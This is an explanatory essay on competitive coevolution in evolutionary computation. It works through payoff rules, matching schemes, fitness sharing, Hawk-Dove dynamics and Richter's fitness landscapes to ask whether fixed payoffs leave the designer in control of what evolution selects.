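# Whether fixed payoff rules keep competitive coevolution under designer control

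## How programs are bred by competition, and what the designer writes

Evolutionary computation is the branch of computer science that breeds programs and designs by copying them with variation over many generations. In one of its methods, competitive coevolution, a program's chance of being copied depends on its results against other programs that are evolving at the same time. Researchers have used this method since the 1980s on problems including board games, steering programs for simulated vehicles and sorting procedures. A designer writes the rules of the contest before the run starts and does not change them during the run. The programs keep changing, and so do the opponents each has to beat, so it is not obvious whether the designer still determines what counts as a good program. The question also bears on a Darwinian argument that competition in markets will select AI agents nobody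 intended.

### An ordinary evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection in a computer. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on competitive coevolution, takes three sufficient conditions for evolution from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. None of these requires anything alive, so a computer can meet them. It can store a population of candidate solutions as strings of symbols, score them, copy high scorers more often than low ones, and alter the copies at random.

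The score is the candidate's fitness, which determines how many copies it leaves. Ordinarily the computer calculates it for each candidate separately, using a formula, called a fitness function, that the designer fixes in advance. Cartlidge illustrates this with a toy problem, finding the 19-character phrase "Rules of Engagement" from random letters. The population holds 100 strings, and a string's fitness is the number of positions at which it matches the phrase. To make a child, the computer picks two parents with odds that favour high scorers, joins the front of one to the back of the other at a random point, and then gives each character a 2 percent chance of changing. The best string in the first population had four characters right. By generation 11 the best had eleven, and the full phrase appeared in generation 44, after about 4,500 strings out of some 6 × 10³² possible ones.

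In this example, a string with one wrong letter scores 18 whichever generation it appears in and however good the other 99 strings are. Its share of the next generation does depend on the other strings, because they all compete for the same 100 places.

### Scores that come from encounters

For many problems nobody has a formula of that kind. According to *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, coevolutionary algorithms address this by adding up the outcomes of interactions among the evolving individuals and using the totals for selection, without an explicit measure of quality.

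Reynolds gives a clear early example in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, where he evolved steering programs for simulated vehicles that play tag. Two vehicles move on an empty plane. The one that is "it" chases the other, moving 25 percent faster in most runs, and a tag reverses the roles. A game lasts 25 steps, and a player's score is the fraction of those steps it spent not being "it". A player that was not "it" for 14 steps therefore scored 56 percent, and its opponent scored 44 percent.

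One round of breeding goes like this:

1. The computer draws six opponents at random from the current population for the program that needs a score.
2. The program plays four games against each of them, from random starting positions, and begins every second game as "it".
3. The computer applies the scoring rule to all 24 games and averages the results. That average is the program's fitness, and 50 percent means that the program is about as good as the population it came from.
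4. To choose a parent, the computer draws seven programs at random and takes the fittest. It does this twice.
5. It splices a piece of one parent's code into the other, in some runs adds a random mutation, and puts the child into the population in place of an existing program.

Reynolds replaced programs one at a time, whereas many algorithms replace a whole generation at once, but the logic is the same. Competitive coevolution differs from the ordinary algorithm in the first two steps. Each round starts with a population that previous rounds have changed, so a program that would have scored 60 percent early in a run may score 40 percent later with the same code.

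Because the vehicles had no momentum, Reynolds knew the perfect strategy, which was to turn straight towards the opponent when chasing and straight away from it when fleeing. He did not use this strategy in the scoring. Playing like the perfect player improved a program's score only to the extent that it helped against the opponents the program drew.

### What the designer writes

The designer's most visible choice is the payoff rule, a fixed table or function that gives each side's score for every possible encounter. In tag, the rule is a function that runs the simulation and counts the steps. It covers any two programs the system can express, including those that did not exist when Reynolds wrote it.

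The designer also decides which programs play each other. In a population of 1,000, a round robin, where every program plays every other, requires 499,500 matches. Giving each program six random opponents takes 6,000, and a knockout tournament takes 999. Reynolds compares several such schemes from the work of the time, including one by Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures each faced only the best creature of the previous generation. The choice affects which programs score well as well as how much computing time is needed. A program that beats nearly everyone but loses to the previous generation's best does very well in a round robin and badly under Sims's scheme, even if the payoff rule is the same.

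The designer then has to turn the results into a single number. Reynolds averaged them. Pete Angeline, whose work on tic-tac-toe inspired the tag experiment, ran a knockout tournament and counted the matches a player won before its first defeat. One early loss could therefore leave an otherwise strong player with a low score.

The variation operators, which mutate programs and recombine parents, determine which new programs can arise from existing ones. They work within a language that the designer also chooses. In tag, this language contained arithmetic, comparisons, the opponent's coordinates and a test for being "it". Reynolds acknowledges that this choice was rather arbitrary and that his own attempts to write a tag player by hand had influenced it. Programs could not exceed 50 elements, or 100 in one run.

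Finally, the designer chooses the starting population, which usually consists of random programs. Most of the first tag players moved around aimlessly. Once the run begins, the computer applies all the designer's choices mechanically. From then on, the run, not the designer, determines the population composition, which is the share of each type of individual present at a given moment.

### Why researchers adopted the method

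Robert Axelrod and John Miller used competitive scoring in the 1980s to evolve strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation and betrayal. The result that drew wide attention came from Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, which used evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of exchanges, each of which compares two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. Shorter networks are better. In 1962 two researchers conjectured that their network of 65 exchanges was the shortest possible for 16 inputs. Others reduced the number to 63, then 62, and in 1969 to 60, which was still the record when Hillis took up the problem.

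He first tried an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations. A network's fitness was the percentage of inputs it sorted correctly, which the computer estimated from a random sample of test cases. He gave every network in the starting population the same first 32 exchanges, which most of the best known designs shared. The encoding also ruled out any network with fewer than 60 exchanges, and the best network from these runs had 65.

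Hillis traced the disappointing result to two faults. The population settled early on local optima, a few decent designs that it could not improve without first making them worse. Most of the tests also became too easy after a few generations, when nearly every viable network passed them, so they hardly distinguished one network from another.

He fixed this by letting the tests evolve too. He called this second population parasites, and each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases. Each network's score came from the group at its location on a grid, and that group earned a point for every case the network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw scored well and multiplied, so the design gradually lost its advantage. The runs no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 exchanges, one more than the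 best human design.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Hillis writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives figures only for the best network from each arrangement, on one problem. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of harder tests from that of a more varied population. The work still started a field, and Cartlidge calls it the first successful use of a coevolutionary algorithm for problem-solving. Reynolds adds a more practical advantage, which is that when evolving players compete with each other, the designer doesn't need an existing expert program to score them against.

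### The Hawk-Dove table

Tag and sorting networks are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have a game with only two types and four numbers. The Hawk-Dove game serves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces it to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, who used it to study animals in conflict over a resource. A Hawk fights for the resource. A Dove makes a show of competing but gives way to a Hawk. The version used from here on has these payoffs, each going to the type named at the left:

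| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs are based on a resource worth 2 and an injury that subtracts 4. When two Hawks fight, each wins the resource half the time and is injured the other half, so the average payoff is half of 2 minus half of 4, or −1. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets the full 2, and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 1 each on average.

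A type's fitness is its average payoff against the population. Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, compute it in this way for a Hawk-Dove table with other numbers, on the assumption that every individual meets every other. If *x* is the share of Hawks, then

*f*(Hawk) = −1·*x* + 2·(1 − *x*) = 2 − 3*x*

*f*(Dove) = 0·*x* + 1·(1 − *x*) = 1 − *x*

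With 20 percent Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff is 1.4 and a Dove's is 0.8. The population average is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92.

To get from fitness to change, theorists use the replicator equation. In words, a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. In symbols, for a type *i* with share *xᵢ* and fitness *fᵢ*, and with *f̄* for the average,

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* (*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

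At 20 percent Hawks, the Hawks' share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096, and the Doves' share shrinks at the same rate because the shares must add up to one. The equation is the standard starting point of evolutionary game theory, and *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys it and many related equations. It is an idealisation. Unlike in real evolutionary algorithms, the population is so large that luck plays no part, and there is no mutation, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

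The population also changes in steps. In the version that Ficici and Pollack use, the computer multiplies each type's share by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. This doesn't work with negative fitness, so the designer first adds a constant to every score. With a constant of 2, Hawks grow from 20 percent of the population to 23.3 percent in one generation. With a constant of 10, they grow only to 20.9 percent, so the constant affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

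Other choices about copying change the result as well as the speed. In Ficici and Pollack's payoff table, a Hawk scores −25 against another Hawk and 50 against a Dove, while a Dove scores 0 against a Hawk and 15 against another Dove. In a population with 55 percent Hawks, the Hawks then score slightly higher than the Doves. Copying in proportion to fitness raises their share to about 56 percent. Under truncation selection, which Hillis also used, the computer discards the worst-scoring half of the population and duplicates the best half. The best half is then all Hawks, so the next generation has no Doves. The copying rule is therefore part of what the designer writes, along with the payoff rule.

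### The question

The four payoffs in the running table stay fixed throughout. Under these payoffs, Hawks are fitter than Doves when they make up 20 percent of the population, but Doves are fitter once Hawks are common enough. On one view, the designer determines which type is fit, because the table already fixes the fitness of each type in every population that could arise. On the rival view, the population does, because the table gives no ranking without a particular mix of opponents, and evolution produces that mix.

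## The argument that whoever writes the payoffs specifies fitness

The case for the designer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The designer writes a function that takes an individual and a population and returns a fitness value.
2. That function never changes during the run.
3. Every population to which the computer applies the function arises from rules and starting conditions that the designer also chose.
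4. So the designer specifies fitness, just as in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, though on a larger domain.

A function's domain is the set of inputs it accepts. In Cartlidge's phrase-matching example, the only input was a string. In the Hawk-Dove game, the inputs are a type and the share of Hawks, and the four payoffs determine each type's fitness at every share from 0 to 100 percent. Similarly, the distance to Paris depends on where a driver is, but moving doesn't change any distance on the road map. On this argument, an evolving population changes which of the designer's fitness values applies, but not the values themselves.

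The larger domain can be enormous. A game with 10 types has 100 payoffs. A population of 100 individuals can divide among those types in about 4.3 trillion ways, and the 100 payoffs determine every type's average score in all of them. The designer will never look at most of these scores, but nobody doubts that Cartlidge specified the fitness of his 6 × 10³² possible strings, and he never looked at most of their scores either.

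Researchers who analyse these algorithms mathematically define fitness as premise 1 does. In *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* (Hevia Fajardo and Lehre, 2023), a fitness measure takes one candidate and the whole opposing population and returns a number. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) applies a similar definition to AI agents. Its first population is twelve short prompts, each telling the same unchanging language model how to negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. An agent scores zero if the two sides reach no deal, and otherwise scores the share of its own total value that the deal captures. An agent's fitness is its average score against a random sample of the current population, as it is for Reynolds's tag players.

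Other researchers say the method does without a fitness function. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) presents competitive coevolution as a way to avoid the difficult task of defining one. This disagreement is mostly about words, because they mean a function that judges a candidate on its own. *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence* points out that it is much easier to define the rules of tennis than the ability to play it. The designer of a coevolutionary run writes the equivalent of those rules, and premise 1 adds only that the rules give each player a fitness once there is a population to play against. Premise 1 is not quite right, because the rules of tennis determine who won a match but don't rank players who have won different matches.

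### Payoffs need a combining rule

Ranking players requires a rule for combining each player's results, and the same payoff table can give different rankings under different rules. The Hawk-Dove calculations so far used the average, which makes the ranking depend on the shares of Hawks and Doves. Suppose instead that the designer uses each individual's worst result, in a population where everyone meets both types. A Hawk's worst result is −1 and a Dove's is 0, so Doves are fitter whatever the shares. If the designer uses the best result, Hawks are fitter, because their best is 2 and a Dove's is 1.

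Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, explored a less obvious rule called competitive fitness sharing, which they tested on the games of Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Each opponent is worth one point, and the computer splits that point equally among all the individuals that beat it. In symbols, the fitness of individual *i* is

*fᵢ* = Σ 1/*Nⱼ*

where the sum runs over the opponents *j* that *i* beat, and *Nⱼ* is the number of individuals that beat *j*.

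Suppose five individuals face four opponents. A and three others each beat the same three opponents. B loses to those three but beats the fourth, which nobody else can beat.

| | Number of wins | Score with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 0.75 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

A leads B by 3 to 1 when fitness counts wins, but B leads by 1 to 0.75 under fitness sharing. Sharing is meant to keep B's unusual ability in the population long enough for others to inherit it. Casas (2015) notes in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* that this reduces the chance of leaving some opponents that no individual can beat.

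B loses its lead as it spreads. Suppose a copy of B replaces one of the individuals that play like A in the next generation, while the four opponents stay the same. Three individuals now beat each of the first three opponents, so A scores 3 × ⅓ = 1. Two individuals beat the fourth, so each B scores 0.5. A simple count of wins would still give A 3 and B 1. Fitness sharing therefore makes an individual's fitness depend on the rivals in its own population as well as on its opponents.

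There are many other payoff rules. For example, in a predator-prey experiment, *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) multiplies the score against each opponent by that opponent's average fitness, so a good result against a strong opponent counts for more.

The choice of rule can make a large difference. In *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001) evolved neural networks to play Go on a small board. With fitness sharing and two other techniques, the networks needed seven generations on average to beat the Go program gnugo. Without sharing, but with the other two techniques, they needed 29. Gnugo plays badly on such small boards, but both versions were tested against it.

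Hevia Fajardo and Lehre proved a stronger result about a game in which each side picks a whole number. In its simplest version, the first player's payoff is the product of the two numbers and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. The equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its number alone, is zero for both. Suppose the first player's current opponents pick −1 and 3. A candidate that picks 5 gets −5 and 15, averaging 5 with a worst result of −5. A candidate that picks 0 gets 0 both times. Scoring candidates by their average favours 5, while scoring them by their worst result favours 0, the equilibrium number.

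Hevia Fajardo and Lehre showed how this difference affects the time two populations need to find the equilibrium. When fitness is the average result, the populations circle the equilibrium and on average move further from it with each lap, and the time they need almost certainly grows exponentially with their starting distance. When fitness is the worst result, the time grows only polynomially. Their proofs cover one simple algorithm on one class of games, but they saw the same pattern in experiments with other kinds of candidates.

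These examples refute the simplest form of the argument. Writing the payoffs alone does not specify fitness, because the same payoffs can produce opposite rankings. But premise 1 survives, since the combining rule is also a fixed function and the designer normally chooses it too. The argument can then be extended to say that whoever chooses all three of the payoffs, the matching scheme and the combining rule specifies fitness.

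The person who specifies fitness need not be the person who wrote the payoffs. In their Go experiment, Lubberts and Miikkulainen took the payoffs from the ancient game, which they simplified slightly for automated play, and the sharing rule from Rosin and Belew. Chong and colleagues wrote a scoring rule for negotiations, but their results also depend on a language model that they did not build. In both cases the researchers specified fitness using parts that other people had made.

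### Random draws, handicaps and archives

Premise 2 also needs some care, because an individual's fitness can vary with the opponents it meets. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes fitness in these algorithms as an estimate from a sample of opponents. In Reynolds's game of tag, for example, the same program could get different scores against the same population, depending on which six opponents it drew. The probability of each score stays fixed, so the function in premise 1 should return a set of probabilities, which is a small change.

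The Go experiment is a harder case for the argument. Lubberts and Miikkulainen evolved two populations against each other and gave the weaker side a handicap, which they raised one point at a time in response to the results, so the same final board could be a loss in one generation and a win in a later one. They also tested networks against a "hall of fame", an archive of the best opponents from earlier generations, so fitness depended partly on populations that no longer existed. A defender of the argument can add the handicap and the archive to the function's inputs. The enlarged function is fixed, because the researchers chose in advance the rules for updating both.

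Premise 3 is true as a claim about where populations come from. Chong and colleagues point out that every later strategy must be one that their merging procedure can reach when applied repeatedly, beginning with the starting prompts. The designer's choices therefore limit which populations can arise. Chance and selection determine which of these do arise, and the designer usually can't predict them. The rival view, that the population determines what is fit, starts from this difference between limiting the possible populations and determining the actual ones.

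### The triviality objection

Premise 2 is rather easy to repair. Whenever something new turns out to affect fitness, the defender adds it to the function's inputs, and the function is fixed again. The same repair works for any process that follows laws, including natural selection in the wild.

By the same reasoning, the laws of physics specify fitness in nature. The number of offspring a moth is likely to leave depends on the moth, the other moths, the birds, the weather and much else. Given a state of the world that includes all of these, the laws of physics determine each moth's likely number of offspring. These laws never change, and every state arises from them and from earlier conditions.

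This conclusion may well be true, but it explains nothing about moths, because it would hold whatever they evolved into. If "specifies fitness" means no more than this, the argument shows only that a coevolutionary run follows rules, which nobody disputed. The comparison with physics is familiar among people who build simulated worlds. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, calls the built-in rules of such a world its "laws of physics" and quotes the theorist Howard Pattee, who wrote that a computer in which artificial life exists must define "an artificial physics".

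It doesn't help the defender much to answer that a payoff rule has an author and physics doesn't. A designer could fill a payoff table with random numbers, pick a combining rule by rolling dice and start the run without looking at either. This designer would satisfy all three premises, but it would be odd to say they decided what counts as fit. The defender has to name something that an ordinary designer has and this one lacks, or something that a designer can do with payoffs and nobody can do with physics.

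### Purpose and the power to edit

One reply is that payoffs reflect a designer's purpose. Reynolds counted the steps that a player spent not being "it" because avoiding that role is the point of tag. Taylor similarly writes that in systems such as Hillis's, the evolving individuals still compete in a game that someone specified from outside, and the aim is to make them good at a particular task. They have no chance to develop new games of their own. A payoff rule can therefore be wrong, in that it can reward something the designer didn't want. The laws of physics that affect moths' survival can't be wrong in this way because they have no purpose.

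This reply restores a real difference between a designed contest and a wild population, and it excludes the designer with the dice. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the original. The designer's purpose in writing a payoff rule is to define what it means to do well in an encounter. The rule for combining results can express a further purpose. A designer who scores players by their worst result presumably wants players that no opponent can exploit, and one who uses fitness sharing wants to keep rare abilities. Both rules still combine results against whichever opponents the run has produced, and the designer may have no purpose that concerns those opponents in particular.

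A payoff can also serve its designer's purpose indirectly. Hillis rewarded his parasites for defeating sorting networks only because he wanted better networks.

Designers do not treat high fitness as proof that they are getting what they wanted. Brandeis University's *Absolute or Relative Fitness* describes a project on the video game Tron that defined fitness as relative success in the current generation. This left the researchers without a direct measure of general improvement, so they relied on signs they considered inconclusive, such as how long the games lasted and how the programs did against a human. Chong and colleagues tested their agents separately against a panel of opponents fixed at the start, and did not use the results for selection. Although they had chosen every part of the fitness calculation, they needed this second measure to find out whether the agents had improved.

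A different reply is that the author of a payoff rule can read it, edit it and withdraw it. In the Hawk-Dove table, an injury subtracts 4. Suppose the designer changes this to 1. Two Hawks that fight now get half of 2 minus half of 1, or 0.5 each on average, instead of −1. With *x* as the share of Hawks,

*f*(Hawk) = 0.5·*x* + 2·(1 − *x*) = 2 − 1.5*x*

*f*(Dove) = 1 − *x*

Hawks are now fitter whatever share of the population they make up, including at shares where Doves used to be fitter. The designer changed the fitness ranking across a range of populations by editing one number, whereas no one can edit a law of physics to change which moths are fit.

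This is a substantial point in the designer's favour, but it has limits. A table with four numbers is easy to read, whereas the payoff rule for tag is a simulation, and reading its code doesn't reveal which of two complicated programs would win. The reply also relies on the designer's power to edit or stop a run, which the argument never mentions. That power is a kind of control, but a designer can specify fitness without having it. Premise 2 says that the function does not change during the run, so the premises would hold even if the designer could no longer change it.

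The two replies apply differently to Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a virtual computer with room for 60,000 instructions, into which Ray put one hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself with occasional errors. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly older ones and those that had made many errors. Ray wrote the environment and the copying rules but no score, so a program was fit if it left copies. Parasites soon appeared, which were programs of 45 instructions that could not copy themselves and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Ray argued that freely evolving programs would discover "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of", whereas a conventional system, as Adami (1995) put it, can never learn anything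 outside the boundaries that its fitness function sets. Ray still had a good deal of influence over what was fit. For example, he could favour long or short programs by changing how processor time depended on a program's length. Taylor argues that specific features of the system and of the first program made the parasites very easy for evolution to find. Ray could read and edit all of this, so the second reply applies to Tierra as much as to tag. The reply from purpose does not apply in the same way, because Reynolds's payoff rule gave every player credit for doing what he wanted, while no rule in Tierra gave programs credit for the increasing diversity and complexity that Ray hoped for.

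## The argument that the population reshapes what is fit

Someone who sides with the population can accept that the payoff rule never changes. The argument concerns what selection does with that rule during a run:

1. Selection responds only to differences in fitness, and individuals earn their fitness against the opponents present now.
2. When the population composition changes, those differences change in size and can change sign.
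3. The composition changes because of earlier selection.
4. So what selection favours at any moment is partly endogenous, meaning that the evolving system itself produces it.

### How Hawks and Doves change places

If *x* is the share of Hawks, a Hawk's fitness in the running table is 2 − 3*x* and a Dove's is 1 − *x*. The Hawks' advantage is therefore 1 − 2*x*, which is negative when Hawks make up more than half the population.

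| Share of Hawks | Hawk's fitness | Dove's fitness | Hawks' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

When Hawks make up 10 percent of the population, a Hawk usually meets a Dove and takes the whole resource, but at 90 percent it usually meets another Hawk and risks injury. The same four payoffs produce every row, yet the ranking in the last row is the reverse of that in the first. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common each type is in the population.

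Under the replicator equation, a population with 10 percent Hawks moves towards 50 percent, because Hawks are fitter than Doves all the way there. As Hawks spread, they meet each other more often, which reduces their advantage to zero. Average fitness falls from 0.98 to 0.5, even though selection favours the fitter type at every step.

On that path the lead disappears but never reverses. It reverses only if the Hawks' share jumps past 50 percent, as happens under truncation selection, which duplicates the best-scoring half of the population. Starting from 10 percent, the Hawks' share doubles to 20, 40 and then 80 percent. Doves are now fitter, so their share doubles from 20 to 40 and then 80 percent, leaving Hawks at 20 percent. From there, selection favours Hawks for two generations, then Doves for two, for as long as the run lasts.

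Premise 2 is much weaker for some payoff rules than for others. If the injury is 1 instead of 4, Hawks are fitter whatever their share of the population, so the population affects only how quickly they take over. The payoffs the designer chooses therefore limit how far the population can reshape what is fit, and in some games a fixed objective describes selection completely.

### Why the sign matters

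The argument might seem too broad, because the number of copies an individual leaves depends on the rest of the population in ordinary evolution too. In Cartlidge's phrase-matching run, earlier selection also produced the rivals each string faced.

Cartlidge separates an individual's fitness score from the number of offspring it leaves. In ordinary evolution, the population affects only the number of offspring, so a single fitness landscape can show every score for the whole run. Each point on the landscape is a possible individual, and its height is that individual's fitness. In coevolution, two individuals can swap ranks as the population changes, so no static landscape is right for the whole run. Cartlidge suggests "seascape" as a better word. At any moment there is still an effective landscape, which is the fitness of every possible individual against the current population.

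The argument needs premise 3 because a landscape can also change for reasons outside the evolving system. In Hillis's first runs, a network's score could change because he drew the test cases at random, but no test became more common because it had exposed a bad network. A designer could also change a fitness function on a timetable. Cartlidge likewise does not count contests against fixed or randomly chosen opponents as coevolution, because those opponents do not evolve in response.

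### Two kinds of fitness

If scores depend on current opponents, a rising score doesn't show that players are getting better. Researchers therefore distinguish subjective fitness, an individual's score against its current opponents, from objective fitness, its quality by a standard that doesn't depend on the current population. Selection acts on subjective fitness, but the designer usually cares about objective fitness.

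One way to measure fitness objectively is to test each candidate against everything it could face. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, Yo and de Jong (2019) chose a problem small enough for this. They compared four ways of evaluating candidates, partly by how well subjective fitness correlated with objective fitness. Their results suggested that combining a plain average score with a second measure might make the evaluation more accurate. The gap between subjective and objective fitness therefore depends partly on the rule for combining scores, which the designer chooses.

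Testing each strategy against every possible opponent does not always produce a ranking. In the Hawk-Dove game, the only possible opponents are Hawk and Dove. A Hawk gets −1 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 and 1, so both average 0.5. To break the tie, the designer would have to give one opponent more weight than the other, and the payoff table does not include such weights.

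Cartlidge argues that anyone who uses coevolution to solve a problem has some objective standard in mind, even if it is difficult to define, while nature has none. He denies any middle ground. In his view, researchers who seem to occupy it have not decided what they want, and without an objective standard they have no grounds to be disappointed with a result. The Hawk-Dove tie supports part of this, in that a designer may well have a standard, but it has to come from outside the payoffs.

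### The numbers game

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised three games in which the objective standard is obvious, because the players are numbers and higher is better. In the simplest game, as Cartlidge describes it, each individual is a string of 100 ones and zeros. Its value, the number of ones, is its objective fitness. Its subjective fitness is the proportion of a random sample of opponents with lower values. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that used the value itself as fitness would solve this problem easily.

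In the lecture slides *Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble describes two populations of 25 individuals that evolved against each other. When each individual faced 15 opponents, both populations reached the maximum. When each faced only one, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning that the members of each population all scored the same and selection had no differences to act on.

Disengagement follows from premise 1. Suppose the values in one population run from 60 to 65 and those in the other from 50 to 55. Everyone in the first population wins every contest and scores 1, and everyone in the second scores 0. Selection then does not favour a 65 over a 60. Mutation continues, and a string with 60 ones has more ones to lose than zeros to convert, so its descendants' values tend to drift downwards until the two ranges overlap again. Disengagement is probably more likely when each individual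 faces a single opponent, because one contest is a poor guide to which individuals are better, so one population can easily fall behind by chance.

In the other two games, each individual has ten numbers, and in the best possible individual every number is 10. The games differ in how they decide a contest.

One game compares two individuals only on the dimension where they differ most. Suppose A has a 10 and nine 3s, while B has ten 6s. They differ by 4 on the first dimension and by 3 on each of the others, so A wins, even though its numbers total 37 and B's total 60. According to Noble, the populations specialised in a few dimensions at a time, and no true generalists evolved. Cartlidge gives a similar example with imaginary tennis players. If one population exploits its opponents' slow reactions by hitting the ball harder, power may keep increasing while accuracy and stamina decline, leaving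 players who cannot cope with a good all-rounder.

The last game compares individuals on the dimension where they are most alike. This allows intransitivity, a cycle of superiority like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Two dimensions are enough to produce one:

| | First number | Second number | Total | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 6 | 7 | B |
| **B** | 4 | 5 | 9 | C |
| **C** | 2 | 4 | 6 | A |

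A beats B because they are closest on the second number, where A is higher. B beats C because they are also closest on the second, where B is higher. C beats A because they are closest on the first, where C is higher. A population of Bs could therefore give way to As and then to Cs, while the total falls from 9 to 7 to 6. Watson and Pollack write that a population in such a cycle "chases its own tail". Noble reports that selection could push objective fitness down in this game, and he rules out random drift as the explanation.

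An individual with ten 10s cannot lose under either of the two strange comparison rules, because no opponent is higher on any dimension. Both rules therefore rank the designer's intended best individual at the top, which weakens the defense that the rules are to blame. But under both rules, the ranking of less perfect individuals depends on their opponents, and evolution has to go through those individuals.

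The simplest game doesn't have this complication. Its payoff rule always favours the higher number and was the same in the runs that succeeded and the runs that disengaged. The number of opponents made the difference. The designer chose that number too, so the failure was within the designer's influence, but a payoff rule that always favours higher numbers was not enough to keep selection favouring them. Watson and Pollack built these games to make such failures visible, so the results do not indicate how often the failures occur in practical problems.

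### Richter's landscapes

An ordinary run measures fitness only for the individuals that exist in it. In *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, Richter (2018) calculated the rest of the effective landscape for some very simple models by scoring individuals from across the whole possible range against the opponents present in each generation. He then compared the result with the objective landscape. He calls the landscapes codynamic because each population's evolution deforms the other's landscape.

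In one model an individual is a single number *s*, and its objective fitness is

*f*(*s*) = ½ + *s*/(1 + *s*²)

This function has a valley at −1, where fitness is 0, and a peak at 1, where fitness is 1. It levels off at one half far away in either direction. Two populations of 24 individuals evolved against each other. An individual's subjective fitness was the proportion of 12 randomly drawn opponents that had lower objective fitness.

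In this model, the two kinds of fitness roughly match when the sample is large and the opponents' objective fitness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An individual with an objective fitness of 0.7 then beats about 70 percent of its opponents and scores about 0.7. Selection soon makes the spread uneven, because it makes some kinds of opponent more common than others.

In Richter's competitive runs, one population searched for the valley and the other for the peak. At the start, when both populations were diverse, the effective landscapes roughly resembled the objective one. Within six generations they had changed greatly. The population searching for the valley now faced opponents that had moved towards the peak. Only candidates near the peak could beat any of them, so the landscape became flat elsewhere and the valley disappeared. The population searching for the peak faced opponents near the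 valley, which almost any candidate could beat, so the peak disappeared from its landscape.

Richter measured the distance between the objective and effective landscapes over 100 runs. The distance stopped changing after a number of generations, so further evolution did not close it. In this kind of model, the distance was very often larger when both populations searched for the same feature than when they searched for opposite ones. A population can therefore reshape what is fit even when the populations' aims do not conflict.

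A large gap between the effective and objective landscapes need not mean a bad result. When both populations crowd around the peak, the two landscapes differ greatly, but the designer may have exactly the individuals they wanted. Richter mentions the tempting assumption that an algorithm works best when the landscapes match, but leaves it for later experiments. *Co-evolutionary dynamics on a deformable landscape*, by Ebner, Watson and Alexander, presents a model in which reshaping can have several outcomes. Species deform the landscape they are climbing and, depending on the conditions, stop changing, cycle or enter an arms race.

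Real games usually have no formula for objective fitness. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, suggests approximating it with a chess-style rating or a player's average score over many tournaments, and treats harmful cycling as a mismatch between the subjective and objective fitness orderings. In one of his examples, a player's rating rises from 1600 to 1630 to 1642 while its tournament scores fall from 4 to 3 to 1. Selection based on scores would come to disfavor this player even though its rating was improving.

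The approximations can also be inconsistent with each other. After two tournaments in the same example, two players have the same average score but slightly different ratings. Richter then simulated many tournaments and found that the number of rock-paper-scissors triangles among the players had little effect on their scores or ratings. This is some evidence that cycles in the results do not cause problems by themselves, but it is weak evidence about evolution because ratings and chance decided the games and the simulation did not breed any players.

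### A moving slice of a fixed function

Defenders of designer control can reply that each effective landscape is a slice of the designer's payoff function, which stays fixed even as the slice changes.

In another of Richter's models the slices are easy to see. Each of two populations supplies a number, here between 0 and 8, and the pair has a joint value of 8 plus twice the smaller number minus the larger. To score a number from one population, the computer pairs it with the best number in the other. Suppose both populations want high values, so that they are cooperating:

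| | Partner's number is 2 | Partner's number is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for 2** | 10 | 4 |
| **Score for 8** | 4 | 16 |

The formula never changes, and its highest score is 16, for a pair of 8s. But while the partner's number is 2, the highest available score is 10, and an 8 scores only 4. A pair of 2s can get stuck, because if either alone changes to 3, the score drops from 10 to 9. As Richter points out, a slice may not include the highest point of the whole surface, and a population can't search for a point outside its slice.

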